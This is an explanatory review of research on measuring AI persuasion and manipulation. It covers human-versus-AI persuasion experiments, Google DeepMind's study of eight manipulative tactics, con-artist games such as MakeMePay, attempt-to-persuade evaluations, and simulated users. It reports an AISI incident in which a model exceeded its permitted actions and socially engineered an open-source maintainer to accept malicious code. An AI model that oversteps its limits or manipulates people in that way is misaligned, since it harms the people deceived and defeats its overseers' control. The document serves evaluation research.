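### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* has by far the strongest human baselines. It reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions, exchanged messages with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes without being told which it was, and then rated the position again. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

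The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, were instructed to persuade with information. The human persuaders ranged from random members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions.

| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 |
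| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8 hours of paid research and about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |

The AI models moved people by about 13 points, 2.7 times the effect of random members of the public but only about 1.6 times the effect of the debaters before coaching. An evaluator could therefore report a very different advantage for the same AI by choosing a different group of humans.

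The experiments gave the humans many advantages. The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who had competed over three weeks. The debaters chose the ten policy positions, picking those they expected to argue best. Every group except the random members of the public competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters and tournament winners also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how their effect compared with the AI's.

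A few people could still have been as persuasive as the AI, even if the average person was not. The researchers estimated a separate effect for each persuader in the first two experiments, and the largest was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's. Their method pulls extreme estimates towards the group average, because a few good results may be luck. Without this adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, but chance would produce about 16 if every persuader were as persuasive as the AI. This is fairly strong evidence that no large group of these persuaders could match the AI.

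Coaching increased the debaters' persuasive effect by only an estimated 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. The coaching tool let them talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. It also showed them how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's view, and what the AI would have said in their place. Afterwards, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims. The gap between them and the AI in the same experiment fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after it.

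The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, but the format may not have suited them. They had to type, they couldn't paste in prepared text, and they couldn't start a reply while the other person was writing. If most of their experience was in person or by phone, the test measures their skill in text chat rather than in their usual job. The human persuaders were also strangers to the participants, and a friend or a family doctor might do much better.

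In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more, and people who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3p more. The interval for the canvassers' effect is wide, from 1.5p to 11.6p, so the AI's threefold advantage is only approximate. The 14.7p difference between the AI and the canvassers is more precise, with an interval from 11.3p to 18.1p. This is good evidence that AI can outperform professionals at changing behaviour as well as opinions, though giving away part of an unexpected £1 is very easy.

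The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, an effect small enough to be due to chance. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger. When participants in the donation experiment got another £1, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

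### Whether tailoring explains the advantage

In nearly all of these tests, the humans and the AI had the same information about their audience. Anthropic's writers and models knew nothing about who would read their arguments. On Reddit, both could read the poster's reasons. In the conversations with debaters and canvassers, neither the humans nor the AI appears to have had a profile of the other person, so both had to rely on what that person typed. The AI's advantage in these studies therefore can't come from having better data, but it could come from making better use of what people said or from something unrelated to tailoring.

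*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested whether the AI was more persuasive simply because it gave people more to read. Debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to write them, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. The researchers created a limited version of the AI that waited about 92 seconds and wrote about 55 words per reply. Its effect was 4.2 points smaller than the unlimited AI's and practically the same as the coached debaters', with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6).

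This is decent evidence that the AI didn't win mainly by being better at tailoring. If it had been much better than the debaters at spotting what mattered to each person, it should have beaten them at equal length and speed too. The interval leaves room for a small advantage in tailoring. Good tailoring may also take space, since a 55-word reply to the voter can address her rent or her other worries, but probably not both. On a 100-point scale, people's ratings of how understood they felt were 6.8 points lower with the limited AI, while their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned were about 11.8 points lower.

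The researchers think the AI's advantage comes mainly from the number of factual claims it makes. The unlimited AI made about 37 claims per conversation, and the limited one made about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Participants were generally poor at telling when a partner was making things up.

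The coached debaters don't fit this explanation so well. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a rise from roughly 3 claims to 4.6. The limited AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive, so the debaters seem to have persuaded people more per claim. They may have chosen claims that suited the person, or explained their claims better. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities, and the 89% figure can't either, because the number of claims wasn't assigned at random.

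Making many claims may also partly replace tailoring. If the model gives the voter 37 claims about immigration, one of them is likely to be about rents, even if the model has no information that she cares about them. The researchers mention this as one possible reason that claims matter. It would also help explain why profiles added so little in the earlier UK experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, since a profile is most useful to a persuader who has room for only one or two arguments.

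The human persuaders reported that in 71% of their conversations they had relied less on facts than on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and careful listening. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. This is only weak evidence, because the persuaders chose their own approach and may have turned to listening when a conversation was already going badly.

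Liu and colleagues suggested a different explanation, that Claude succeeded in their quiz because it sounded more certain. Claude used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more often than the humans did, and persuaders who used more of them tended to be more persuasive. This explanation doesn't seem to hold in general. In the experiments with experts, the AI used fewer of these words than the humans, and adjusting for them didn't reduce its advantage.

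If AI's advantage depends on writing quickly and at length, it should be smaller in speech. A debater who types 54 words in 95 seconds manages about 34 words a minute, and most people talk several times faster. A chatbot can't speak much faster than a person without becoming hard to follow. GPT-4o's weak results with voice in 2024 fit this explanation, but GPT-4o is much older than current models, so those results are little evidence of how a current model would compare with a good canvasser on the phone.

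## Measuring manipulation and its effect on behaviour

A test for manipulation has to record the model's tactics as well as what the person later believes and does, because survey answers alone can't distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion. In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study that recorded both for 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Each participant considered a question about public policy, investing or health. Google DeepMind (2026) describes these evaluations as the foundation for its tests of new models, including Gemini 3 Pro.

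### One participant's path

Suppose a woman in the UK joins the public policy part of the study. The program picks one of three policies for her at random, and she gets the question of whether police should use live facial recognition in public places. She rates her support at 40 out of 100, which counts as mild opposition. The program then randomly picks a side to promote, in this case support, and puts her in one of three conditions:

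- **Cards:** she reads six flip cards with ready-made arguments for the policy, such as that cameras help police find missing children.
- **Goal only:** she talks to a model with instructions to win her over, which say nothing about manipulation.
- **Goal plus tactics:** she talks to a model with the same goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics.

If she gets a model, she has at least five exchanges with it. She then rates the policy again. Suppose she now answers 75. The program tells her that local civic groups are partners in the study and asks whether she would anonymously sign a petition. If she agrees, she can add a short statement of her own. She can also donate some or all of her £3 bonus to a campaign group, in steps of 10%. The petition and the group always match her final opinion, so at 75 she sees the ones in favour of facial recognition. She can't leave the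 browser window during the study, because a quick search would show that the group doesn't exist. The researchers tell her this in a debriefing at the end.

The other two parts work in much the same way. In the finance part, people divide an imaginary £1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, then divide it again after the cards or the conversation. The program then locks their choice. They can ask to discuss it with a professional adviser, and either keep an extra £1 or stake it on their strategy. In the health part, people choose between two invented supplements, for example a sleeping tablet that works within 20 minutes but leaves 30% of users groggy, and a slower one with few side effects. They can ask for a health adviser or give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement.

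### How answers become odds ratios

Akbulut and colleagues sort people by their initial ratings instead of reporting the average change. When the cards or the model argued against someone's initial view, her belief "flipped" if her rating crossed the midpoint of 50. When she started out neutral or already on the promoted side, her belief "strengthened" if she moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Someone who starts at 60 therefore has to move 20 points, while someone who starts at 90 has to move only 5.

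These rules can count a small change as a success and a large one as a failure. A person who goes from 49 to 51 has flipped, but a person who goes from 5 to 49 has not. The share of people who flip therefore depends on both how far the model moved them and how many started near the middle.

In the policy part, 174 of the 553 opponents who read cards flipped, as did 232 of the 508 who talked to the goal-only model. The odds ratio compares the two:

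cards: 174 / 379 = 0.459

goal only: 232 / 276 = 0.841

odds ratio: 0.841 / 0.459 = 1.83

The share who flipped was 31% with cards and 46% with the model. The table gives the share for the cards and the odds ratios for both model conditions, with 95% intervals.

| Outcome | Cards | Goal only | Goal plus tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy:** belief strengthened | 47% | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) |
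| Belief flipped | 31% | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) |
| Signed petition | 34% | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) |
| Donated | 12% | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
| **Finance:** belief strengthened | 17% | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) |
| Belief flipped | 35% | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) |
| Asked for adviser | 17% | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) |
| Staked bonus | 52% | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
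| **Health:** belief strengthened | 58% | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) |
| Belief flipped | 46% | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) |
| Asked for adviser | 20% | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) |
| Paid for trial | 10% | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |

The model was clearly better than the cards at changing beliefs about policy and investments. On health, it was better only at flipping beliefs, and only when it was told to manipulate. When it was given only a goal, it strengthened fewer people's beliefs than the cards did.

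### Whether people acted differently

People are poor judges of what influenced them, which is one reason to measure behaviour. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) describes an experiment in which 86% of participants followed Claude's advice but only a small fraction acknowledged that it had played a role in their decision. A researcher who only asked people whether the AI had swayed them would probably miss most of its influence. Following advice isn't evidence of manipulation, though, since the advice may have been good.

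In Google DeepMind's study, behaviour changed less than belief. The model had a significant effect on two of the six behaviours, petition signing and staking the bonus. About 40% of people signed the petition after talking to the model instructed to manipulate, compared with 34% of those who read cards. For the other four behaviours, the intervals are consistent with no effect.

The petition result also adds little evidence about behaviour beyond the belief results. Only signatures for the promoted side count, and people see that petition only if they end up on that side. A model that flips more beliefs will therefore collect more signatures even if it makes nobody more willing to sign. Assuming that people who began neutral or on the promoted side stayed there, the published counts give rough signing rates, among everyone who ended up on that side, of 49% after reading cards, 50% after talking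 to the goal-only model and 52% after talking to the model with manipulative tactics. Most of the extra signatures seem to have come from more people holding the view. Offering every participant both petitions would be a better test.

The bonus in the finance part has a different problem. People stake it on whatever strategy they settled on, and the stake counts towards this outcome whether or not the model recommended that strategy. Some of the increase from 52% to about 62% could come from people who rejected the advice and felt surer of their own plan after arguing about it.

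*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer difference between effects on belief and effects on behaviour, in experiments with 3,996 Americans. Models argued for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about, and could substantially raise or lower belief in it. But when participants then wrote mock social media posts, arguments against the conspiracy had greatly improved what they wrote, while arguments for it had made little difference. If real posts follow the same pattern, measuring only belief would overstate how dangerous the models are, at least as a way of spreading conspiracy theories from person to person.

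### Why more tactics did not reliably mean more effect

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to check every reply in the policy conversations for eight tactics: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning an out-group, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, attempts to make people doubt their own perception, and attempts to make them doubt the people and institutions around them. At least one of these appeared in 30.3% of replies when the tested model was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was only given a goal, so a campaign may get manipulative replies without asking for them.

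These percentages are rough, because people disagree about what counts as manipulation. The judge was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples that outside experts had labelled, but it matched lay raters' labels only 57.3% of the time on a harder set with many borderline cases and no obvious negatives. When experts reviewed a few of the hard cases, their agreement with the judge was slight (0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and their agreement with the lay raters was no better than chance. The instruction still almost certainly increased the use of these tactics, because the judge would have to make very different errors in the two conditions to produce a threefold gap where no real difference existed.

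The instructions to manipulate had much less effect on the participants. In the policy part, 46% of opponents switched sides after talking to the model given only a goal, and about 49% did after talking to the model also told to manipulate. The difference is roughly 3.5 percentage points, with an interval from about −2.5 to 9.5.

The instruction to manipulate made a significant difference to three of the 12 outcomes in the table: strengthened beliefs in finance, and both kinds of belief change in health. But the estimate was at least as high with the instruction as without it for all 12. The same people contributed to several outcomes, so this is weaker evidence than 12 separate experiments would be. It still suggests that the instruction helps a little, and that the study was too small to detect the effect in most cases. Akbulut and colleagues are right that propensity is a poor guide to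 efficacy, but their results don't show that manipulation is useless.

One likely reason for the small difference is that about 70% of replies contained none of the eight tactics even when the model had instructions to use them. Conversations in both conditions were mostly ordinary argument, which may have caused most of the persuasion.

Some tactics may also backfire. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. None of the tactics had a significant association with behaviour. These are only correlations, and how a conversation is going could affect which tactics the model uses. If the woman in the example keeps rejecting arguments for facial recognition, the model may try to make her feel guilty about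 victims of crime. Appeals to guilt would then be more common in conversations that were already failing to persuade. Randomly assigning each conversation a single permitted tactic would show which tactics work.

The health results are the best evidence that the instruction to manipulate can matter, since it raised the share who flipped from 41% to 55%. But Akbulut and colleagues measured tactics only in the policy conversations, so it's unclear whether tactics caused the increase. In the health conversations, participants found the goal-only model very repetitive and rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.3 in the policy conversations. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. With instructions to manipulate, the knowledge rating rose to 3.3, perhaps because the longer instructions gave the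 model more to say.

### Why results did not carry across domains or countries

When the model was instructed to manipulate, its odds ratio for strengthening beliefs was highest in finance because the cards it was compared with strengthened only 17% of people's beliefs there. The odds ratios were 4.76 in finance, 1.46 in policy and 1.04 in health, but the share of people whose beliefs the model strengthened was lowest in finance, at 49%, compared with 56% in policy and 59% in health.

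The health cards looked like focus-group reviews, with lines about falling asleep in 15 minutes, while the finance cards gave the views of supposed analysts. A personal story may simply be more convincing than an analyst's summary. The outcomes aren't quite comparable either, because moving imaginary money between funds is different from agreeing more strongly with a policy.

The model probably had some real advantage in finance. It flipped 65% of people there, compared with 55% in health and 49% in policy, even though the finance cards flipped fewer people than the health cards did. Akbulut and colleagues seem right to conclude that a developer can't test a model on politics and assume that the result holds for investment advice.

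People in India differed significantly from people in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in only 5 of 12. In the policy and health parts, for instance, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to sign up for something or give up money. Because these comparisons pool everyone in a country, including the people who only read cards, they show that participants in India responded differently to the study as a whole, but not that the model had a different effect there.

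Suppose 20% of people in one country donate after reading cards and 25% after talking to the model, while in another country the figures are 10% and 13%. People donate at different rates in the two countries, but the odds ratio is about 1.3 in both. To find out whether the model's effect holds across countries, researchers would need to compare the odds ratios, which takes many more participants. The policies and the value of the bonuses also varied by country, so even a difference in odds ratios might come from the materials rather than the participants. Still, the study doesn't show that a British result holds in India, so it would be unwise to assume that it does.

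### The smaller tests before a release

A developer that releases several models a year is unlikely to recruit 10,000 people for each. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a smaller version with 610 participants in the UK, of whom 189 read cards and 421 talked to a model. The model had instructions to persuade them and a set of manipulative tactics it could use. No participants talked to a model that had only the goal of persuading them, without the tactics.

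Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models beat the cards on most measures, but the difference between the two models was not significant. Google DeepMind judged that the results were not close to its alert thresholds.

The lack of a significant difference is fairly weak evidence that Gemini 3 Pro was no better at manipulation. If each model talked to 421 people, which is a generous assumption, and a little under half of them started on the opposite side, as in the March study, then about 190 people per model could flip. A comparison of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 14 percentage points, such as 49% of people flipping with one model and 63% with the other. It would usually miss an improvement half as large. Several small improvements in a row could also go unnoticed if each new model were compared only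 with the one before it. Comparing every model with the same cards would help if the test were large enough.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives much less detail about the next model. It reports a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for belief change, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro, and says the model did not reach the alert threshold, but gives no sample size, interval or starting share. An odds ratio of 3.6 would raise the share of people who flip from 31% to 62%, or the share whose beliefs strengthen from 17% to 42%, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the cards performed. The highest of several uncertain estimates also tends to be too high, and the highest estimates for the two models may come from different questions. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, complained that Google ran its safety tests but published only a quick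 summary.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) covers the subject in about 15 pages, with separate parts on elicitation and on testing by independent groups.

### What the cards leave mixed together

The odds ratio of 2.10 against the cards includes the effect of any manipulation, but also of every other difference between a conversation and a short text, such as extra facts and the chance to respond. Hackenburg and colleagues found that factual claims explain much of how persuasive a conversation is, so a model could score highly on this measure without manipulating or tailoring anything.

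The goal-only condition helps a little to isolate the effect of manipulation, but that model still used manipulative tactics in 8.8% of its replies. A cleaner comparison would add a model instructed to persuade people honestly and avoid all eight tactics. If it flipped as many people as the manipulative model, the result would measure persuasion in general. Such a model could still cause harm, but developers would need different safeguards, because filtering out manipulative replies would do little to reduce its effect.

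None of the conditions isolates the effect of tailoring, because both models could adapt to what people said and neither received a profile. The study therefore can't show whether knowing about a person makes them easier to manipulate. Akbulut and colleagues leave highly personalised techniques to future work.

The researchers already ask some of the questions a profile would need. In the finance part, people report how they feel about risk and take a short test of financial knowledge, and in the health part, they report how much they think about their health. These questions now come after the final decisions. The researchers could move them to the start for everyone and add one condition in which the model gets each person's answers along with the same instructions to manipulate. If a participant has agreed that uncertainty keeps her from buying stocks, a model promoting the steady fund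 might dwell on people who lost everything in a crash, whereas a model without her answers might talk about average returns.

Comparing this new condition with the existing goal-plus-tactics condition would measure the added effect of tailoring from a profile. Groups with a mismatched profile or a scripted chatbot would also be useful checks.

The sample size needed would be an obstacle. The policy part had a little over 500 people per condition who could flip, enough to detect an added effect of about 9 percentage points. Detecting an effect of 3 points would take about 4,400 such people per condition. To get that many, researchers would have to recruit nearly 10,000 people per condition, almost as many as in the whole March study. They would need considerably fewer if they analysed the full 0–100 ratings and adjusted for people's first answers, instead of recording only whether someone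 crossed 50.

### What researchers cannot ethically test

Developers worry that a model could get people to lose their savings, stop taking medicine or hand over control of a computer system. No ethics committee could reasonably approve an experiment that tried to cause any of these harms. Google DeepMind's study used invented funds, supplements and campaign groups, and participants in the UK policy part could give up at most £3. A Google DeepMind committee, staffed and chaired by academics from outside the company, approved the Gemini 3 Pro study.

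Attempts at serious manipulation do happen outside approved experiments. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a summary of research by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an incident in one of the institute's own tests last summer. A model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge went beyond its permitted actions and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. It used social engineering, which means tricking or pressuring people to get past security. The attempt was much closer to the feared harm than getting someone to sign a petition. But one incident can't show how often such attempts would succeed, and researchers can't repeat it on hundreds of unwitting maintainers to find out.

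The ethical limits can bias results in either direction. Small stakes probably make people easier to persuade, because giving away £1 hurts much less than giving away £10,000. But researchers also have to restrain the model, which can make it less persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues could prompt it to behave more adversarially towards simulated users than would have been acceptable with people. About five exchanges with an unfamiliar chatbot are also a poor substitute for months with one that someone trusts. The most informative experiment about severe harm might combine detailed personal data with participants who are lonely, ill or in debt, but it would also be among the hardest to justify.

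An experiment that creates false beliefs on purpose is easier to defend when researchers can undo the effect. After the models had argued for a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues gave participants a correction, which reversed the increase in belief. This defence only applies to harms that a correction can repair.

A study could also vary the stakes within a range that participants agree to beforehand. It could give people a bonus of £1, £10 or £50 at random and measure how much of it the model gets them to risk on a bad investment. If the model's influence fell sharply between £1 and £50, that would be some evidence that it couldn't talk people out of their savings. If its influence hardly fell at all, a result from a £1 experiment would deserve more weight.

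## Replacing human participants with models

Getting ethical approval, recruiting participants and waiting for them to finish can take weeks, so developers struggle to repeat a human experiment for every new version of a model. Results from one version may not apply to the next. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) tested successive versions of Google's Gemini Pro and found that the models' willingness to argue for harmful acts rose and fell sharply between releases, with no overall trend.

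Many evaluators replace human participants with models that simulate users. Simulated users can hold far more conversations than a human study could collect, and researchers can expose them to tactics that would be unethical to try on people. But a model playing a voter may not change its stated opinion for the reasons a voter would, which matters especially when measuring tailoring.

### Giving a simulated user a profile

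To test tailoring on a simulated version of the voter who worries about her rent, a researcher could follow these steps:

1. Write instructions for the simulated user that give her age, her politics, her worry about rent and her current support for tighter immigration limits, say 40 out of 100.
2. Tell a second model, the persuader, to raise her support. In the tailored condition, give it her profile as well.
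3. Let the two models exchange a fixed number of messages.
4. Ask the simulated user to rate her support again.
5. Repeat this with many profiles, and compare the tailored, generic and control conditions.

The profiles in actual tests are often much less detailed. Akbulut and colleagues ran simulated conversations alongside their human study of manipulation, using four personas that combined low or high expertise with low or high resistance. The personas did not include a job, home or worries, so the persuader had little to tailor its arguments to.

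The instructions for the least resistant personas also described them as tending to accept the assistant's advice. A test of how far such a simulated user changes its mind would partly measure how well the model follows that instruction. Akbulut and colleagues avoided this problem by using the conversations only to count the persuader's manipulative tactics.

### Games with a fixed goal

Games are easy to score because the persuader has one specific goal. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) reports results from two games in which GPT-4o is always the target.

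In MakeMePay, the tested model plays a con artist, and GPT-4o plays someone who has just received $100 and should use it rationally. The two models talk, and OpenAI records whether GPT-4o pays and how much. Over 1,000 games per model, GPT-4.5 received a payment most often, in 57% of games. But the model behind deep research, OpenAI's tool for long research tasks on the web, took the largest share of the available money, at 21%.

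GPT-4.5 often asked for only $2 or $3. If it had received $3 in every successful game, it would have taken less than 2% of the money. An evaluator worried about fraud would presumably care more about the total than about the number of payments, and so would rank the two models in the opposite order.

In MakeMeSay, the tested model gets a secret codeword, such as "crate", and tries to make GPT-4o say it. GPT-4o learns about the game only at the end, when it has to guess the codeword. The tested model must not say the word first, and it wins if GPT-4o says it and then can't identify it as the codeword. GPT-4.5 won 72% of these games, while the deep research model won only 24%, less than GPT-4o won as the manipulator. The deep research model extracted the most money but was fairly bad at steering a conversation, so a single score for "manipulation" would not show this difference.

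Neither game tests tailoring, because the persuader gets no profile of its target and GPT-4o plays the same role every time. A trick that works once will probably work again, which is less likely when each target is a different person. A researcher could adapt MakeMePay by giving each target a different worry, such as a medical bill, and revealing it to the con artist in half the games. That would measure how much tailoring adds to persuasion, but only in terms of how readily GPT-4o gives away imaginary money.

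Game scores also leave out practical limits on misuse. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) argues that the tool is badly suited to mass persuasion because it is slow, wordy and expensive to run. The argument is reasonable for large campaigns but matters less if the target is one official.

### Counting attempts at harmful persuasion

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tests whether a model will attempt harmful persuasion. In its Attempt to Persuade Eval, the model receives an instruction to convince a user of a statement, followed by a message in which the user explains their view. The topics range from whether cake is better than pie to terrorism recruitment. The attempt rate is the share of cases in which the model tries to persuade the user.

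The test can reveal a gap in safety training. According to Kowal and colleagues, leading models refuse nearly every direct request for help with a crime, but many would readily persuade someone else to commit one. In the August 2025 results, four prominent models argued for nearly every controversial claim and conspiracy theory. On clearly harmful topics, even the most cautious of the four tried to persuade about a quarter of the time.

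By February 2026, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted persuasion on clearly harmful topics. They also refused 15–20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control of AI, which earlier models had almost never refused. By contrast, Gemini 3 Pro attempted about 90% of the clearly harmful requests on its low reasoning setting, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only about 25% on its high reasoning setting.

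The wording of the prompt mattered less. The original prompt described the task as a research study and told the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. With both sentences removed, the attempt rate was still 75%. Anyone reporting a single rate for a model should therefore state the settings, and probably test more than one.

A low attempt rate is good evidence that a model's safety training works on prompts like these, but it is no evidence that the model would be unpersuasive if someone bypassed that training. Kowal and colleagues suggest that Gemini 3 Pro is probably both more willing and more able to persuade than its predecessor, because its estimated odds of flipping a belief more than doubled in Google's own human test. That is a fair reading of the estimate, but the test was too small to establish it, and the attempt rate adds little support.

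The test involves tailoring, since the prompt tells the model to build on the user's reasoning. But it doesn't measure how closely the argument fits the user, or compare that argument with a generic one. A useful extension would be to send each request twice, once without a user profile and once with a profile showing that the user was, say, recently bereaved. If the model refused no more often with the profile, it would be willing to exploit that vulnerability.

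### Shanghai AI Laboratory's simulated voters

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes a rare direct comparison in which the same ten models tried to persuade both people and a simulated voter. The human part had 8,913 participants and nine topics, including nuclear power and gene editing of unborn babies. People rated their agreement from 1 to 10, then talked to a model that posed as a helpful assistant while arguing against their view. OpenAI's o4-mini played the simulated voter, with starting opinions distributed like the participants'. An attempt counted as successful if the final rating moved at all in the intended direction.

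| Persuader | Success with people | Success with simulated voter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.1% | 93.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.3% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.4% | 85.6% |
| o4-mini | 54.3% | 54.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49.7% | 80.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.1% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 47.2% | 61.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 47.2% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o | 43.5% | 89.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 41.1% | 49.1% |
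| **Average** | **51%** | **76%** |

The simulated voter was clearly easier to persuade than people were. This could change a safety decision, because Shanghai AI Lab recommends an early-warning line that corresponds to a success rate of 60%. Only one of the ten models exceeded that line with people, but eight did with the simulated voter.

Shanghai AI Lab sees some promise in simulated voters because the overall trends look similar to those with people. The rank correlation between the two sets of results is about 0.49, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. With ten models, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.9, so this is weak evidence that the simulated voter can rank persuaders. Most of the disagreement comes from two models. GPT-4o came second with the simulated voter but ninth with people, while o4-mini came ninth with the simulated voter, which was also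 o4-mini, and fourth with people. The other eight were in nearly the same order on both lists, but a developer wouldn't know in advance which models to leave out.

The human figures also have a weakness, because there was no control group. Some people who give an extreme rating will give a milder one the next time, even if nobody tries to persuade them in between. The models always argued against people's initial views, so this drift would often count as successful persuasion.

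Shanghai AI Lab reports an average shift of 2.05 points for people and 2.78 for the simulated voter. These averages are harder to interpret because they probably leave out conversations in which the rating didn't move as intended. Qwen 2.5 72B, for example, succeeded with only 41.1% of people, and its reported average shift is 1.83 points, with a standard deviation of 1.42. If that average included everyone, the standard deviation would have to be at least 2.2.

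The latest edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of ten newer models on a simulated voter but reuses the human results from 2025. The new models succeeded in 82.2% to 98.8% of conversations, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro sharing the top score. The paper concludes that current reasoning models are significantly more persuasive than earlier ones. That may be true, but the new evidence comes entirely from conversations between models. The scores are also so close to 100% that the test could barely detect further improvement.

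In a second test, the simulated voter cast a final vote on a ballot measure. A vote unrelated to the persuader's goal would count as a success half the time. Success rates ranged from 65.3% for GPT-5.2 to 94.4% for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8, which had the lowest score in the first test. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between the two tests is only about 0.1, so they can't both be good measures of general persuasiveness.

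Liu, Yu and colleagues also showed that the choice of model to play the user can change both how persuasive a system appears and how it ranks against others. They trained two Qwen models to resist persuasion, using 9,566 records of human behaviour. This reduced the average shift in opinion by about 60% for the smaller model and 49% for the larger. Of eight persuaders, o4-mini was the third weakest against the original version of the larger model and the strongest against the trained version.

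None of this measures tailoring. The instructions in the 2025 edition describe the voter only as intelligent and civically engaged, and the persuader gets no profile of the voter.

### Why simulated users could exaggerate tailoring

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares individual judgements by people and models, and finds only slight agreement on whether a single argument changes someone's mind, with a kappa of 0.079 to 0.178. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If people and models each judged half of the arguments persuasive, these values would mean they agreed 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

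Models also gave more weight than people did to topical similarity, formatting and signs of credibility, and less to new content, assertive language and emotional appeals. This could bias a test of tailoring in either direction. A tailored argument will usually repeat topics from the profile, which may make it more persuasive to a simulated user than to a person. But if the argument plays on someone's fears, it may persuade a simulated user less than it would persuade a person.

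A more basic problem is that simulated people may be too much alike. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026), which replaces the participants in a belief-change experiment with models, cites earlier findings that simulated populations don't match the full variation among real people, including within subgroups. If simulated renters always worry about rent, for example, knowing that someone rents will be far more useful to a persuader than it would be with real renters, who disagree about what matters.

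Suppose message A, about competition for flats, moves people who worry about rents by 6 points and others by 2. Message B, about public services, moves the first group by 3 points and the second by 5. In reality, 60% of renters and 40% of homeowners worry about rents. In the simulation, all renters do and no homeowners do. Half of the population rents, and the campaign knows only whether each person rents.

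| Who gets what | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Message A for everyone | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Message B for everyone | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| A for renters, B for homeowners | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| Added effect of tailoring | 0.3 | 1.5 |

The simulation gets the effect of each generic message exactly right but makes tailoring look five times as useful as it is. A developer who validated it only on generic messages would miss this error. The problem could be worse when the persuader and the simulated user are models trained on similar data, because both may have the same stereotype of a renter.

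### Manipulative tactics in simulated conversations

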